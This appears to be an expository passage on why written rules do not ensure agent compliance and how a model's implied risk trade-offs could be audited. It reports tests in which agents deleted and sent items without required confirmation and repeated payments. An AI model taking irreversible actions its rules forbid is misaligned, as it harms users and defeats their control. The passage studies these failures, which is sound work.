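Agents sometimes ignore rules stated in plain words. In one set of tests in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a small model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation, even though its system prompt told it to confirm before any irreversible action. The paper cites ClawsBench, which tested agents on mock email, calendar and document services and found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. The paper also cites an experiment on more capable agents in which a request arrived twice or the result of the first attempt was still pending. The agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of those episodes, which in ordinary use could mean paying a bill twice.

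A rule in the prompt can also fail because the model never tries the behaviour the rule describes. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, so training had no correct behaviour to reward. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded on all the new cases.

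All these figures come from test environments, often built to provoke mistakes, and several come from small models. They are good evidence that a written rule doesn't ensure compliance, but poor evidence of how often deployed agents cause unrequested damage. Users set different tasks and may notice a mistake before it matters. Estimating that rate would require records of what agents did in ordinary use and what their users had wanted.

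### Auditing a judgement

A weighted sum is easy to inspect. Anyone with access to the car's objective can divide $1.5 million by 40 cents to find how many minutes the car will give up to prevent an injury. A language model has no such formula to inspect, and its description of its priorities may not match its behaviour. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. These can reveal a model that deletes files without asking, but they are less useful for detecting one that stays within the rules and takes slightly too much risk on every trip.

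An auditor can recover some rates by treating the model like the passenger in a survey, or like an objective in the indifference-point test. Suppose plan B costs $1.30 more than plan A in wear and risk at the designer's prices, and the model chooses plan B when it saves four minutes but not when it saves three. Its choices imply that a minute is worth between 32.5 and 43 cents. The auditor should then repeat the questions with different wording, with less time to decide, and after a few unrelated trips. If the answers stay the same, the model has a rate that a regulator could check.

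If the rates vary as much as the favours did, the auditor has no single rate to approve. The passenger can still give instructions in words, and the model can still use its judgement about kerbs, ambulances and missed flights. But the designer should keep the limit on risk to cyclists in separate software that checks every plan, where nothing said in the car can change it.
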